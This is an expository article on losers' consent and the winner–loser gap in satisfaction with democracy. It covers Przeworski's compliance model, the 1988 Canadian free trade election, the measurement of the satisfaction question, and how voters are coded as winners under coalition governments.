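# Losers' consent and the gap between election winners and losers in satisfaction with democracy

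## What losers' consent means and why elections need it

Voters on the losing side of an election live for several years under a government they voted against, pay for programs they oppose and obey laws they may think unjust. A democracy lasts only if most of them accept the result and the winners' right to govern. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. The subject has become a large field of survey research because, in nearly every democracy, people who voted for the losing side report less satisfaction with the way democracy works than people who voted for the winners. Much of this research concerns the causes of this difference, called the winner–loser gap, and in particular whether institutions that share power among parties make it smaller.

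Researchers usually define a winner as someone who voted for a party that entered government after the election, and a loser as someone who voted for a party that did not. They disagree about how to classify voters when several parties govern together.

### What losers agree to

The standard definition comes from *Losers' Consent* (2005), a book by the political scientists Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as accepting the election result, recognizing the new government's right to carry out the policies it thinks appropriate, and abiding by those policies.

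Voters can meet some of these demands and not others. A voter may concede that the other side won the most seats and still believe that a government with 40 percent of the vote has no right to rewrite the tax code. Another may think the government has no right to rule but obey its laws because the police enforce them, which is compliance without consent. *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, makes this distinction by describing consenting losers as accepting the result "voluntarily".

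Losers can consent to an election result without liking it or approving of the government. They may expect the government to do badly and spend the next four years trying to remove it. Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan, in *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, distinguish "graceful" losers, who recognize the legitimacy of a decision that went against them, from "sore" losers, who challenge it.

Losers' consent also presupposes an honest vote, and rejecting a rigged one is not a democratic failure. *Learning to Lose* (Anderson and Mendes 2005) compares three presidential elections from 2000. In Peru, Alejandro Toledo refused to accept the first-round result amid charges of vote rigging and withdrew from the runoff, and several people died in the unrest that followed. Venezuela is the more troubling case because opponents and supporters of Hugo Chávez fought in the streets even though outside observers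 judged the contest mostly fair. In the United States, the result was so close that both camps believed they had won. The Supreme Court settled it, and the protests soon faded.

Consent is hard to measure by asking people about it directly. In *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) showed 5,370 German adults five invented election results each, with the parties' seats and the coalition that followed, and asked how acceptable they would personally find each one on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rated 55 percent of the outcomes below the midpoint, but leaned toward joining a protest against only 23 percent. People can evidently dislike a result without wanting to contest it. But the 55 percent probably also reflects dislike, since someone who calls a coalition unacceptable may still accept that it has the right to govern.

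In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support from diffuse support. Specific support is approval of what a political system currently delivers. Diffuse support is attachment to the system itself, which Easton compared to a reservoir of goodwill that helps people accept outcomes they dislike. Election losers routinely face such outcomes. They have good reason to lower their specific support, so their consent depends on diffuse support.

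Satisfaction with democracy, the attitude researchers measure most often, is closer to specific support, so Tomic and colleagues object to studies that treat a satisfaction gap as a lack of consent. Some disappointment among losers is normal wherever parties take turns in power. Tomic and colleagues review mixed evidence on support for democracy as the best system of government. Jou (2009) found no gap in commitment to democratic norms in Asian countries, while Singh and colleagues (2011) found losers slightly less supportive in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Easton's two kinds of support are also hard to separate in data. Anderson and Mendes point out that indicators of the two generally correlate strongly, so the distinction has mattered mainly as a concept.

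### Why losers comply, and why they keep competing

The political scientist Adam Przeworski asked why losers would comply if they had no goodwill toward the system. In the opening chapter of *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he described democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections." Its outcomes are binding but temporary. Losers must accept them but keep the right to run again, bargain, lobby and go to court.

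Przeworski gave a simplified version of the argument in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). Suppose a coin toss, perhaps with an unfair coin, picks the government. The winners take a share x of what there is to divide, more than half but less than all, and the losers get 1 − x. The rules require the winners to toss the coin again when their term ends, and the incumbents win that toss with probability e. Complying is worth (1 − x) + V to the losers, where V is the present value of all later rounds and depends on e and x. The losers compare that sum with R, the expected value of a violent conflict. The winners make the same kind of comparison before deciding whether to hold another toss. If both sides do better under the rules than by fighting, both follow the rules, even if neither feels a duty to.

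Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner of each election gets 0.7 per term and the loser gets 0.3, and that each term counts nine tenths as much as the one before it. If both sides always have an even chance of winning the next election, the loser can expect a total of 4.8, with 0.3 from the current term and 4.5 from later ones. If a revolt would be worth 4.5, the loser complies. If incumbents instead win nine elections in ten, the loser's expected total drops to about 4.3, and the loser does better by revolting. But if the winner got only 0.55 per term, the loser's total would be about 4.8 even with that incumbent advantage, and the loser would comply. Losers may therefore accept defeat because they have a good chance of winning next time or because the winner gets only a little more than they do. Power-sharing institutions work by limiting what the winner gets.

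Przeworski argues that the two sides toss coins, rather than agree once and for all on a split that reflects their strength, because nobody can write a contract for every contingency. Whoever controlled the matters it left open could use that control to weaken the other side until the contract was worthless. So rivals fix what they can in a constitution and take turns controlling the rest.

Some theorists hold that taking part in a vote creates a duty to respect its result, but Przeworski rejected this, adding, "I know no evidence to the effect that participation induces compliance." In his account, voting leads losers to comply because it shows each side how many people support the other, and so who would probably win a fight. He conceded that the number of supporters stops predicting the winner once professionals do the fighting, but argued that votes still reveal who would resist, and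 over what.

This explains compliance but not consent, because the actors in the model do not recognize anyone's right to govern. It also fits parties and armed movements better than individual voters, who cannot launch a revolt alone, though parties do need followers. The incentive to comply can weaken. Good Authority's 2023 essay *Why do election losers accept their losses?* applies the argument to the United States after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. If one party tries to overturn a result, the other may conclude that it will never get a fair chance again once it loses power, and so have less reason to play by the rules.

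William Riker, who brought mathematical models of voting into political science, was interested in what losers do between elections. *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (Nurmi 1983) sets out his argument. Unlike a bidder who loses an auction, a voter who loses an election has to live with the winner's policy, a public "bad" that nobody can decline. That gives losers a strong incentive to change the outcome, and Riker thought they usually could, because majorities are unstable. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three policies in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b by two to one, and b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. Whichever policy is in force, two thirds of the voters prefer the same alternative to it. Losers become winners by finding an alternative that beats the current policy, or by raising a new issue that splits the majority behind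 it.

Nurmi objects that this fits any course of events, since rulers who stay in power can be explained by the losers not yet having found their issue, and rulers who fall by the losers having found it. Rules about what may come to a vote can also make real majorities more stable than the model implies. Riker is more convincing on motive. Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, argues that politicians out of power give political life a rhythm that observers of those in office tend to miss. The same motive may also lead people who keep losing under one set of rules to try to change the rules.

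### Canadian voters in 1988

Canada's 1988 election was an unusually clear test of how much ordinary losers concede to the winners. In January of that year, the Conservative government signed a free trade agreement with the United States. Both opposition parties opposed the deal, and the Liberal majority in the Senate held up the legislation until voters could decide. The prime minister called an election for November 21. The Conservatives kept their majority of seats with about 43 percent of the vote, and in the last week of the campaign slightly more Canadians opposed the agreement than supported it, 45 percent against 42. Losers who wanted to reject the result could point to these figures.

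*Accepting the Election Outcome* (Nadeau and Blais 1993) used the 1988 Canadian national election study. Interviewers telephoned 3,609 people during the campaign and reached 2,922 of them again after the vote; 2,115 of these also returned a questionnaire by mail. One question was whether the Canadian people, through the election, had given the Conservative government the right to implement the free trade agreement with the United States. Ninety-three percent of winners and 58 percent of losers said yes, so most losers accepted the government's right to carry out the policy at issue in the campaign.

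The share who granted that right also rose with political participation, from 42 percent at the lowest of four levels to 54, 60 and 61 percent. This is weak evidence that participation increases consent, though it seems to be the evidence that Przeworski, six years later, did not know of. Nadeau and Blais acknowledged that they had measured acceptance only once, after the election, and people who already trust elections may take part in them more. They also pointed out that some respondents may have answered "no" because they wanted a referendum on trade, and others because they objected to the electoral system rather than to elections. Still, the question was about the government's right to act, which is central to consent, and most later surveys ask about something less direct.

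Anderson and colleagues extended the study of losers' consent from single countries to many, and their 2005 book set the agenda for most later research. They asked how losers respond to losing and how a country's political institutions shape that response. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, an important part of the project was to learn how support for the system differs between winners and losers in new and old democracies. Answering these questions requires surveys with the same questions in every country and a way to classify the countries.

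### Sorting countries

Scholars usually classify democracies using Arend Lijphart's distinction between majoritarian systems, which concentrate power in the largest party, and consensual ones, which share it among several. Britain is the standard example of a majoritarian system, since one party commonly governs alone and few institutions can stop it. In Switzerland, the standard consensual example, several large parties govern jointly on a permanent basis. Most countries fall somewhere in between. As Anderson and Mendes note, the type of democracy determines how far the winners may do as they like and what rights the losers have to prevent it. Anderson and Guillory (1997) were the first to test whether the satisfaction gap differs between the two types.

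Proportional representation is the electoral part of the consensual pattern. It gives a party with 30 percent of the votes about 30 percent of the seats. Britain and Canada use the plurality rule, where the leading candidate in each district wins its only seat. Under that rule, the same 30 percent could bring many seats or very few, depending on where the party's voters live. Proportional systems often set a minimum vote share. In Germany, a party normally needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament. Parties above that threshold get seats in proportion to their votes, even though voters also elect district representatives.

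Proportional rules seldom give one party a majority, so they usually lead to coalition government. Blais and colleagues observe that Germany has had majority coalitions since the Second World War. The parties negotiate after the vote, so supporters of the third-largest party may end up winners while supporters of the largest end up losers.

### Two surveys and one subtraction

Most of the comparative evidence comes from two sources. One is the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a common set of questions that national research teams in dozens of countries have added to their post-election surveys since 1996. It reaches people while the result is fresh and covers many kinds of institutions. Tomic and colleagues used it to study 35 elections in 30 countries, and Daoust and Nadeau also relied on it in *Elections and Satisfaction with Democracy* (2023). Because all voters in one election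 share the same institutions, tens of thousands of respondents in 35 elections provide only 35 cases for comparing institutions.

The European Social Survey interviews people in European countries every two years, regardless of when elections are held. Some respondents have just voted and others last voted three years ago, so researchers can see whether the gap between winners and losers fades over a term. When an election falls within the interviewing period, they can also compare people interviewed shortly before it with people interviewed shortly after. However, many respondents have to remember a vote from years back, and some remember it wrongly.

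Computing the gap takes one subtraction. Researchers often convert the answers about satisfaction to a scale from 0 to 1, average them among winners and among losers, and take the difference. If winners average 0.62 and losers 0.52, the gap is 0.10, or 10 points. The same 10 points can come about in very different ways, as three invented countries show:

| | Winners before the election | Winners after | Losers before | Losers after | Gap after |
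|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 10 points |
| Country B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 10 points |
| Country C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 10 points |

Three countries could have the same gap in satisfaction with democracy between election winners and losers for different reasons. In country A, winners became more satisfied after the election, while losers' satisfaction did not change. In country B, losers' satisfaction fell by 10 points after their defeat. In country C, the losers were already less satisfied before the election, which changed neither group's satisfaction. Only B gives much reason to worry about the effect of losing, but researchers cannot distinguish it from A and C with only a survey taken after the election.

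The gap also doesn't show the overall level of satisfaction. Winners at 0.32 and losers at 0.22 also produce a gap of 10 points, in a country where few people are satisfied. Averages hide divisions among the losers too. After the Brexit referendum, 57 percent of the losers who accepted the result were satisfied with democracy, compared with 37 percent of those who did not accept it, according to figures on an LSE blog.

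Comparisons between institutions have the same problem. Suppose a country adopts power-sharing and its gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. Losers' satisfaction may have risen from 0.52 to 0.58, as reformers hope. Or winners' satisfaction may have fallen from 0.62 to 0.56 because they now have to share the government with parties they dislike, while losers' satisfaction did not change.

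## What the question about satisfaction with democracy measures

Nearly all research on the winner–loser gap relies on one survey question. The standard version in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems asks people how content they are with the working of democracy in their country and offers four answers. The top one is "very satisfied" and the bottom one "not at all satisfied", with "fairly satisfied" and "not very satisfied" in between. The European Social Survey asks "how satisfied are you with the way democracy works in [country]?" and takes answers from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied).

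Other surveys depart further from this wording (Valgarðsson and Devine 2021). The World Values Survey long asked about the way democracy "is developing", but its latest rounds ask about the political system instead. The International Social Survey Programme asks how well democracy works, from very poorly to very well, and does not mention satisfaction.

Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, puts such different answers on the 0-to-1 scale by subtracting the lowest possible answer and dividing by the range, so "fairly satisfied" becomes 0.67 and a 7 out of 10 becomes 0.7. The converted numbers look more alike than they are, because a one-step change in someone's answer is worth 0.33 on the four-point scale but only 0.1 on the longer one.

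### What an answer might express

Voters who answer "not very satisfied" could mean several things. They may doubt that democracy is a good way to run a country. They may believe in democracy but think their own parliament, courts or parties work badly. They may dislike the current government, or be unhappy about prices and hospital queues without blaming anyone in particular.

The meaning of the winner–loser gap depends on what people are reporting when they answer the question. If they were reporting their belief in democracy as an ideal, a gap would mean that election losers think less of democracy itself. If they were reporting only their approval of the government, a gap would exist almost by definition, since losers are people who voted for someone else.

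Canache, Mondak and Seligson (2001), in *Meaning and Measurement in Cross-National Research on Satisfaction with Democracy*, examined the question using their own survey in Romania and the Latinobarómetro, a regular survey of Latin American countries. They found that it measures support for the people in office, for the political system, and for democracy as a form of government, so two people who give the same answer may be judging different things. Baviskar and Malone, in *What Democracy Means to Citizens*, add that what people judge may vary by social and cultural group, with some rating the economy and others civil liberties, public services or law and order.

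Linde and Ekman (2003), in *Satisfaction with democracy*, argued from surveys in Central and Eastern Europe in the late 1990s that the question measures how people think democracy performs in practice, and that researchers should not use it to measure support for democratic principles. Most researchers now accept this. *The costs of electoral fraud*, a study of electoral integrity and the winner–loser gap, adopts their reading, and Dawson describes a scholarly consensus that the question measures contentment with the political system as a whole. Such contentment falls somewhere between approval of a particular government and attachment to democracy.

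Researchers agree only loosely on what the question measures. Poses and Revilla (2021), in *Measuring satisfaction with democracy*, note that researchers have used it to measure at least 13 concepts. Singh and Mayne (2023), in *Satisfaction with Democracy*, reviewed a literature of more than 400 publications and still found gaps and disagreements, with measurement among their main concerns.

The economy affects how people answer the question. The Pew Research Center (2024) found that 88 percent of Poles who thought the economy was doing well were satisfied with democracy, compared with 23 percent of those who thought it was doing badly. Part of that difference is probably partisan, because government supporters tend to rate both the economy and democracy more favorably.

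Valgarðsson and Devine found a clearer indication in the British interviews for one wave of the European Values Study, which happened to span 2008 and 2009. Satisfaction was much lower among the 1,431 people interviewed in 2009, a year of economic crisis and political turmoil, than among the 424 interviewed in 2008. Belief in democracy as an ideal is unlikely to change that much in a few months.

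### How far surveys agree

Valgarðsson and Devine also checked whether different surveys give similar results for the same country in the same year. They collected 2,086 surveys conducted in 140 countries between 1973 and 2018 and calculated the share of satisfied respondents in each. They then correlated these shares between survey projects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares from two projects always move together, and 0 that they are unrelated.

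The regional barometer surveys correlate at 0.86 with the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems and at 0.85 with the European Social Survey. The full set of correlations ranges from 0.61 to 0.99, but the lowest is based on only 12 country-years and the highest on only 3.

Different surveys mostly show the same countries as more satisfied with democracy and the same rise or fall in satisfaction, but they often show different levels. In several much-studied countries, the trends differ too. In the United Kingdom, for example, satisfaction rose in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, but fell in the British Election Study.

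Surveys can also differ in what they find about individuals. In Spain in 2004, more educated people were markedly more satisfied in the Eurobarometer but no more satisfied in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. Valgarðsson and Devine did not compare election winners with losers, but such comparisons call for the same caution. If the gap is 10 points in one survey and 7 in another, the difference may come from the surveys rather than the elections. Agreement between surveys suggests that they measure the same thing, but it does not show what that thing is.

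A person's answer is surprisingly unstable. Poses and Revilla report on 725 people in the United Kingdom who answered the question twice in one European Social Survey interview, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the labels at the ends of the scale changed, from "extremely satisfied" and "extremely dissatisfied" to "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". A third of the respondents chose the same number both times, and 8 percent moved between the satisfied and dissatisfied halves of the scale. The share of dissatisfied people fell from 44 percent to 35 percent.

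Poses and Revilla estimated how much of the variation in answers is error, using experiments in which respondents rated the economy, the government and democracy on one scale and later rated all three again on another. Consistency in answers about the same topic across scales reflects the attitude, consistency across topics on the same scale reflects the way people use that scale, and the rest is random. Error accounted for 54 percent of the variation on a four-point scale (the length most surveys use), about 30 percent on the European Social Survey's standard scale, and 16 percent on the best eleven-point scales.

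Random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in averages over thousands of winners and thousands of losers, so they have little effect on the difference between the two averages. But they do widen the spread of the answers. Researchers often express the gap as a fraction of the standard deviation, the typical distance of answers from their average, and this makes the gap look smaller than it would on a more precise scale.

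### From dissatisfaction to refusing consent

None of this settles whether dissatisfied losers also withhold their consent. Tomic and colleagues tested the connection by asking whether winning and losing change people's support for democratic norms as much as they change satisfaction. Their main data are the 35 post-election surveys from 2016 to 2021 in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5: that a strong leader is good for the country even if that leader "bends the rules to get things done", and that what the majority wants should always win out, even when it conflicts with minority rights.

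Tomic and colleagues expected winners to agree with both more than losers would, because fewer limits would help the government that winners support and leave losers exposed to its decisions. They compared people within the same election and adjusted for age, gender, education, political interest and how extreme their views were.

Winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers on a five-point scale, or about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Part of this gap comes from party size, because people who vote for large parties are more satisfied and large parties enter government more often. When Tomic and colleagues adjusted for the size of each voter's party, the gap fell to 0.19. The gaps on the two norms were about a third as large, and each was 0.06 after the same adjustment. Across individuals, satisfaction was almost uncorrelated with either norm, so knowing how satisfied people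 are barely helps predict whether they want limits on the majority.

This kind of comparison cannot show that winning caused the differences, so Tomic and colleagues added two cases in which the outcome became known while interviews were still under way.

After New Zealand's 2017 election, the governing National Party had the most seats, and most observers expected it to form a coalition with a smaller party, New Zealand First. On October 19 New Zealand First chose Labour instead. Interviewers spoke to 1,019 people before the announcement and 789 after it. Before the announcement, supporters of the two main parties were almost equally satisfied with democracy, at 3.56 for Labour and 3.54 for National. Afterward, satisfaction among National voters was 0.30 points lower, a quarter of a standard deviation, while Labour voters' satisfaction had not changed.

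That last result also suggests that the question measures more than whether people like the government. If it measured only that, Labour voters should have become more satisfied when their party unexpectedly took office.

National voters' support for the two norms did not change. Labour voters became more favorable to a leader who bends the rules, by a fifth of a standard deviation. This is the only sign in the New Zealand data that winning weakens people's commitment to limits on power. The change is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but it is one of four comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result in four independent comparisons.

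In Chile, Gabriel Boric defeated José Antonio Kast in the presidential run-off of December 19, 2021, partway through the second wave of an online panel survey. The survey did not ask about satisfaction with democracy, so Tomic and colleagues used trust in the government, on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust rose by 0.63 points among Boric's voters, again a quarter of a standard deviation, and did not change among Kast's voters. The election had no significant effect on answers to any of the questions about democratic norms. The Chilean case is the weaker of the two, partly because Boric did not take office until March 2022. People who said in December or January that they trusted the government may have meant either the outgoing or the incoming one.

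| | Satisfaction or trust | Majority over minority rights | Strong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 elections, gap between winners and losers | 0.19 on a 1–5 scale (0.33 without adjusting for party size) | 0.06 on a 1–5 scale | 0.06 on a 1–5 scale |
| New Zealand 2017, after the coalition surprise | National voters down 0.30 on a 1–5 scale; Labour voters unchanged | No change in either group | Labour voters up a fifth of a standard deviation; National voters unchanged |
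| Chile 2021, after the run-off | Boric voters up 0.63 on a 0–10 scale; Kast voters unchanged | No significant change | No significant change |

The satisfaction gap grew with affective polarization, which is warmth toward one's own party combined with hostility toward its opponents. Among the least polarized voters in the 35 elections there was no substantial gap, but among the most polarized it reached about 0.5 points, mainly because polarized losers were less satisfied. The most polarized winners and losers supported democratic norms about as much as the least polarized ones, although Tomic and colleagues had expected polarization to erode that support.

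People may tell an interviewer what sounds respectable instead of what they think. In five of the countries, some respondents answered online and others spoke to an interviewer. Tomic and colleagues found no systematic sign that online respondents were more willing to endorse unlimited majority rule.

A more serious limitation is that neither statement is about consent in the strict sense. A loser who thinks that minority rights should limit the majority can still fully accept that the other side won and has the right to govern. The 1988 Canadian survey came closer with a question about the government's right to carry out the trade agreement, on which winners and losers differed by 35 percentage points. Losers can apparently agree with winners about general principles and still deny the government's right to make a particular decision.

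More direct measures also correlate imperfectly with each other. In the German survey by Blais and colleagues, people who found an invented election outcome less acceptable were more willing to protest against it, with a correlation of −0.67. But the researchers had assigned a protest score of zero to everyone who rated an outcome's acceptability at 5 or above. Among the people who answered both questions, the correlation was only −0.26.

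A satisfaction gap is therefore good evidence that losing makes people less satisfied with how their democracy works, at least where researchers can rule out differences that existed before the vote, but it is poor evidence that losers reject the result. The gap can still serve as a warning. Dawson cites research in which dissatisfied people were more likely to vote for populist and radical right parties, some of which challenge democratic institutions once in power.

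Tomic and colleagues offer two explanations for why norms hold up when satisfaction does not. People may be more principled than researchers expected. Or they may be acting shrewdly, because winners know that they will lose one day, and anyone who hates the other party has good reason not to want it to inherit a government without limits. The second explanation is close to Przeworski's account of why parties comply, and like that account, it works only as long as people believe that the next election could change who governs.

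### Winners' restraint

Research on the gap has concentrated on losers, and scholars long assumed that satisfied winners were good for democracy, or at least harmless. Governments in Hungary and Poland, among others, have since weakened the institutions that limit them while keeping broad support at elections. Winners' restraint is the willingness of a government's own voters to respect minority rights and legal limits on that government. A survey of satisfaction would not detect a lack of this restraint, because winners who approve of an attack on the courts may be very satisfied with the way democracy works.

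Several studies find less restraint among winners than Tomic and colleagues do. Mazepus and Toshkov (2021), whose work on European democracies Tomic and colleagues review, are among the researchers who found winners more likely than losers to defend incumbents who weaken parliament, bypass other branches of government or attack the independence of judges. In experiments on how citizens react as a government's violations of procedure accumulate, Werner, Bertsou and Marien (2023) found winners in the United Kingdom more willing than losers to accept them. Studies in Turkey and Nigeria suggest a similar pattern.

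The difference may arise because it is easier to agree that minorities have rights than to object when one's own party breaks a rule to achieve something one wants. The experiments put people in the second situation.

Tomic and colleagues left out elections in countries that scored too low on an index of electoral democracy, including Turkey's 2018 election. In a survey experiment, Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt (2022) found that polarization in Turkey greatly widened the gap between winners and losers in tolerance for a president who expands his own powers. The reassuring result from the 35 elections may hold mainly where institutions still work, and Tomic and colleagues warn against extending it to extreme cases of democratic decline.

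A dangerous minority can also be invisible in averages. Blais and colleagues, citing Cohen and colleagues (2023), point to the attacks on the US Capitol and on government buildings in Brazil as evidence that a losing incumbent can mobilize supporters against an election result. Such attacks can happen even if the typical loser still accepts democratic norms.

Tomic and colleagues argue that winners who tolerate abuses were mostly less committed to democracy before they won. They rely on a study of seven European countries by Svolik and colleagues (2023), in which supporters of populist, radical or nationalist right parties were the least likely to punish their own side for undermining democracy, whether or not such parties had governed in their country. If they are right, asking voters before an election what they would let their own party do would be a better way to gauge the danger to democracy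 than measuring their satisfaction afterwards.

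## Who counts as a winner when parties share power

Every estimate of the winner–loser gap depends on whom researchers counted as winners. Classifying voters is easy when one party governs alone, because everyone who voted for another party lost. When parties form coalitions, a party can gain votes but lose office, or the reverse, so its voters may be winners in one sense and losers in another.

Researchers usually count voters as winners if their party entered government, because parties in office decide policy. This government criterion has four main alternatives. Under the largest-party criterion, winners are people who voted for the party with the most votes, which news media often present as the victor. Under the gain criterion, they are people whose party increased its share of votes or seats since the previous election. Under the district criterion, they are people whose chosen candidate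 won the local seat. Under the subjective criterion, they are people who say, when asked, that the party they voted for won.

### One German election, coded by each criterion

In Germany's September 2013 election, Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) nearly won a majority of seats. Their coalition partner, the liberal FDP, fell below the 5 percent threshold and lost all its seats. Merkel then formed a government with the Social Democrats (SPD), which had been the largest opposition party.

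The last column of the table comes from Plescia's *On the Subjectivity of the Experience of Victory* (2019), which used surveys in Lower Saxony and Bavaria and left out voters who answered "don't know".

| Party | Vote share (change) | In government | Largest party | Gained votes | Gained seats | Voters who felt it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 41.5% (+7.7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 98% |
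| SPD | 25.7% (+2.7) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 45% |
| Left Party | 8.6% (−3.3) | No | No | No | No | 64% |
| Greens | 8.4% (−2.3) | No | No | No | No | 8% |
| FDP | 4.8% (−9.8) | No | No | No | No | 3% |
| AfD | 4.7% (new party) | No | No | Yes | No | 84% |

Winners made up 67 percent of voters if they are defined as people who voted for a governing party, 42 percent if they had to vote for the largest party, and at least 72 percent if their party only had to gain votes. SPD voters, a quarter of the total, were winners under the first definition but losers under the second. Voters for the AfD, a new right-wing party, were winners if the test is gaining votes but not if it is gaining seats.

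Voters' feelings about whether they won do not closely follow any of these criteria. The Left Party and the Greens received almost the same number of votes, and both did worse than in 2009, but Left voters were eight times as likely to feel that they had won. Plescia points out that the Left's leading candidate, Gregor Gysi, presented third place as a huge success. SPD voters were divided, and another fifth did not know whether their party had won. They answered soon after the vote, before a coalition had formed, so these figures do not show how they felt about their party entering government.

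Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list, so winning the district vote has to be defined separately. The Greens won a single district in 2013, in Berlin. A voter there who supported the Greens with both votes helped elect a member of parliament, but Rich and Treece (2016), in *Losers' and Non-voters' Consent*, would code that person as a loser on both. They count a district vote as a winning one only if the candidate's party joins the government, because they argue that a member in opposition can deliver little policy.

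When votes for governing parties count as winning, the share of winning list votes in the German post-election surveys rose from 50 percent in 2009 to 73 percent in 2013, largely because the SPD joined the government. In both years, winners averaged above 2.8 on a four-point scale of satisfaction with democracy, and losers averaged below 2.5. Voting for a losing district candidate was associated with a larger drop in satisfaction than voting for a losing list, perhaps because the candidate is a local figure. Losing on both ballots was associated with a smaller drop than the sum of the two. The two kinds of losing are hard to separate, however, because most people vote for the same party on both ballots. The correlation between them was 0.81 in 2009.

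Candidates matter less to satisfaction with democracy where voters choose among names on a party's list. Democratic Audit's *Choosing winning candidates in proportional systems does not increase voter satisfaction* (2019) reports that, in one such system, voting for candidates who were not elected lowered satisfaction. Voting for elected candidates raised it only if they were among the most popular, and then no more than voting for the party list did.

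### Winning votes without office, and office without votes

The government and gain criteria can give opposite results, as they did for two parties in Sweden's 2014 election. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, rose from 5.7 to 12.9 percent of the vote and became the third-largest party, but the other parties refused to govern with them. The Social Democrats formed a minority cabinet with the Greens, who entered national government for the first time even though their vote had fallen from 7.3 to 6.9 percent. The government criterion therefore counts the Greens' voters as winners and the Sweden Democrats' voters as losers, while the gain criterion does the reverse.

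The Sweden Democrats' voters also had more influence than the word "loser" suggests. That December their party defeated the government's budget in parliament by voting for the opposition's.

Parties that support a cabinet without joining it are harder still to classify. After Denmark's 2015 election, the Liberal Party formed a government alone, though it had lost more than a quarter of its seats. Three parties supported it from outside, and one of them, the Danish People's Party, had won more votes than the Liberals. The Social Democrats came first and gained seats but lost the prime minister's office. About 20 percent of voters were winners if only the cabinet's voters count, and just over half were if the supporting parties' voters count too. *Own-Party Bias* (Baekgaard 2021) uses the broader definition, which is common in research on countries with minority governments.

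One approach is to treat winning as a matter of degree. Blais, Morin-Chassé and Singh (2015), in *Voters who support under-represented parties are more likely to express dissatisfaction*, describe 13 election studies in Canada, France, Spain, Germany and Switzerland that questioned the same people just before and just after the vote. People became more satisfied with democracy if their party did well in votes or in seats. Cabinet seats raised satisfaction further, especially if the party held most of them. This suggests that a junior partner's voters gain some satisfaction from their party being in office, but less than the leading party's voters do.

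Voters became more dissatisfied when their party won many votes but few seats. When a party got more seats than its votes warranted, its voters' satisfaction rose more than that of voters for equally successful parties. People apparently notice an unfair electoral system mainly when it hurts them.

### What makes voters feel that they won

Plescia analyzed 8,320 voters in Austria, Canada, Germany and Spain to explain who felt that their party had won. Each additional percentage point of vote share raised the probability of feeling like a winner by about 1.7 points, and each point gained since the previous election raised it by about 8. Voters seem to compare their party with its own past more than with its rivals. Entering government also had a large effect.

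Expectations and loyalties also affected whether people felt like winners. A gain in votes mattered less if they had expected their party to do well, and a large vote share mattered more if they liked the party a lot. Stiers, Daoust and Blais (2018), in *What Makes People Believe That Their Party Won the Election?*, had reached similar conclusions. According to later articles, they found that voters whose party improved on its last result could feel that they had won even if it was in opposition, and that people who identified with a party were more inclined to see it as the winner whatever the result.

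Baekgaard measured this inclination with a survey just after the Danish election, in which 862 people rated nine parties on a five-point scale from clear loser to clear winner. On average, they rated the party they had voted for about half a point higher than the others, after allowing for differences between the parties' results. Even voters whose party had lost both seats and office did this, though the tendency was stronger when a party had gained one and lost the other. Coalition systems produce many such mixed results, so they leave voters more room to decide that they won.

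In Canada, by contrast, the outcome was clear to almost everyone. The Bloc Québécois went from 2 seats to 10 in 2015, but only 13 percent of its voters felt that it had won. In Austria in 2017, every Peter Pilz List voter who called the party either a winner or a loser chose winner, although it had barely entered parliament. Plescia found that Canadians were less likely to feel like winners than voters elsewhere even when their parties performed equally well, but four countries are too few to show that the electoral system was the reason.

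### Whether the feeling explains the satisfaction

If satisfaction came from the joy of victory, the subjective criterion would be the best one, and opposition voters who felt victorious should also become more satisfied. *Are People More Satisfied with Democracy When They Feel They Won* (Daoust, Plescia and Blais 2021) tested this with seven surveys from Canada, Germany and Spain between 2011 and 2015. Among people who had voted for a party that entered government, 93 percent felt their party had won, as did 16 percent of those who had voted for an opposition party. The table shows how many points each group's satisfaction changed between the interviews before and after the election.

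| | Felt their party won | Felt their party lost |
|---|---|---|
| Party entered government | +9.1 (2,632 voters) | +5.2 (141 voters) |
| Party went into opposition | +1.7 (664 voters) | +1.5 (3,302 voters) |

Opposition voters who felt like winners gained almost nothing over opposition voters who felt like losers. Government voters gained more whichever way they felt.

Daoust and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, here the feeling of winning, from the rest. Voting for a party that entered government raised satisfaction by between 4 and 10 points, depending on the survey. The part that passed through the feeling of winning ranged from −1.6 to 2 points and was never statistically significant. They concluded that voters probably respond more to the prospect of policies they like than to the pleasure of victory,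 and advised caution in using the phrase "winner–loser gap".

The evidence is strongest for Canada's national election, where a sample of 3,291 voters gave a fairly precise estimate. In Lower Saxony's regional election, the feeling of winning accounted for nearly half of the estimated effect, but the margin of error was so wide that the true share could have been anything from none to all. Five of the seven surveys covered elections that led to one-party governments, so the result comes mostly from places where few voters could doubt who had won. Only 141 people who voted for a governing party felt that they had lost, so it is hard to say how much the feeling matters to people whose party takes office.

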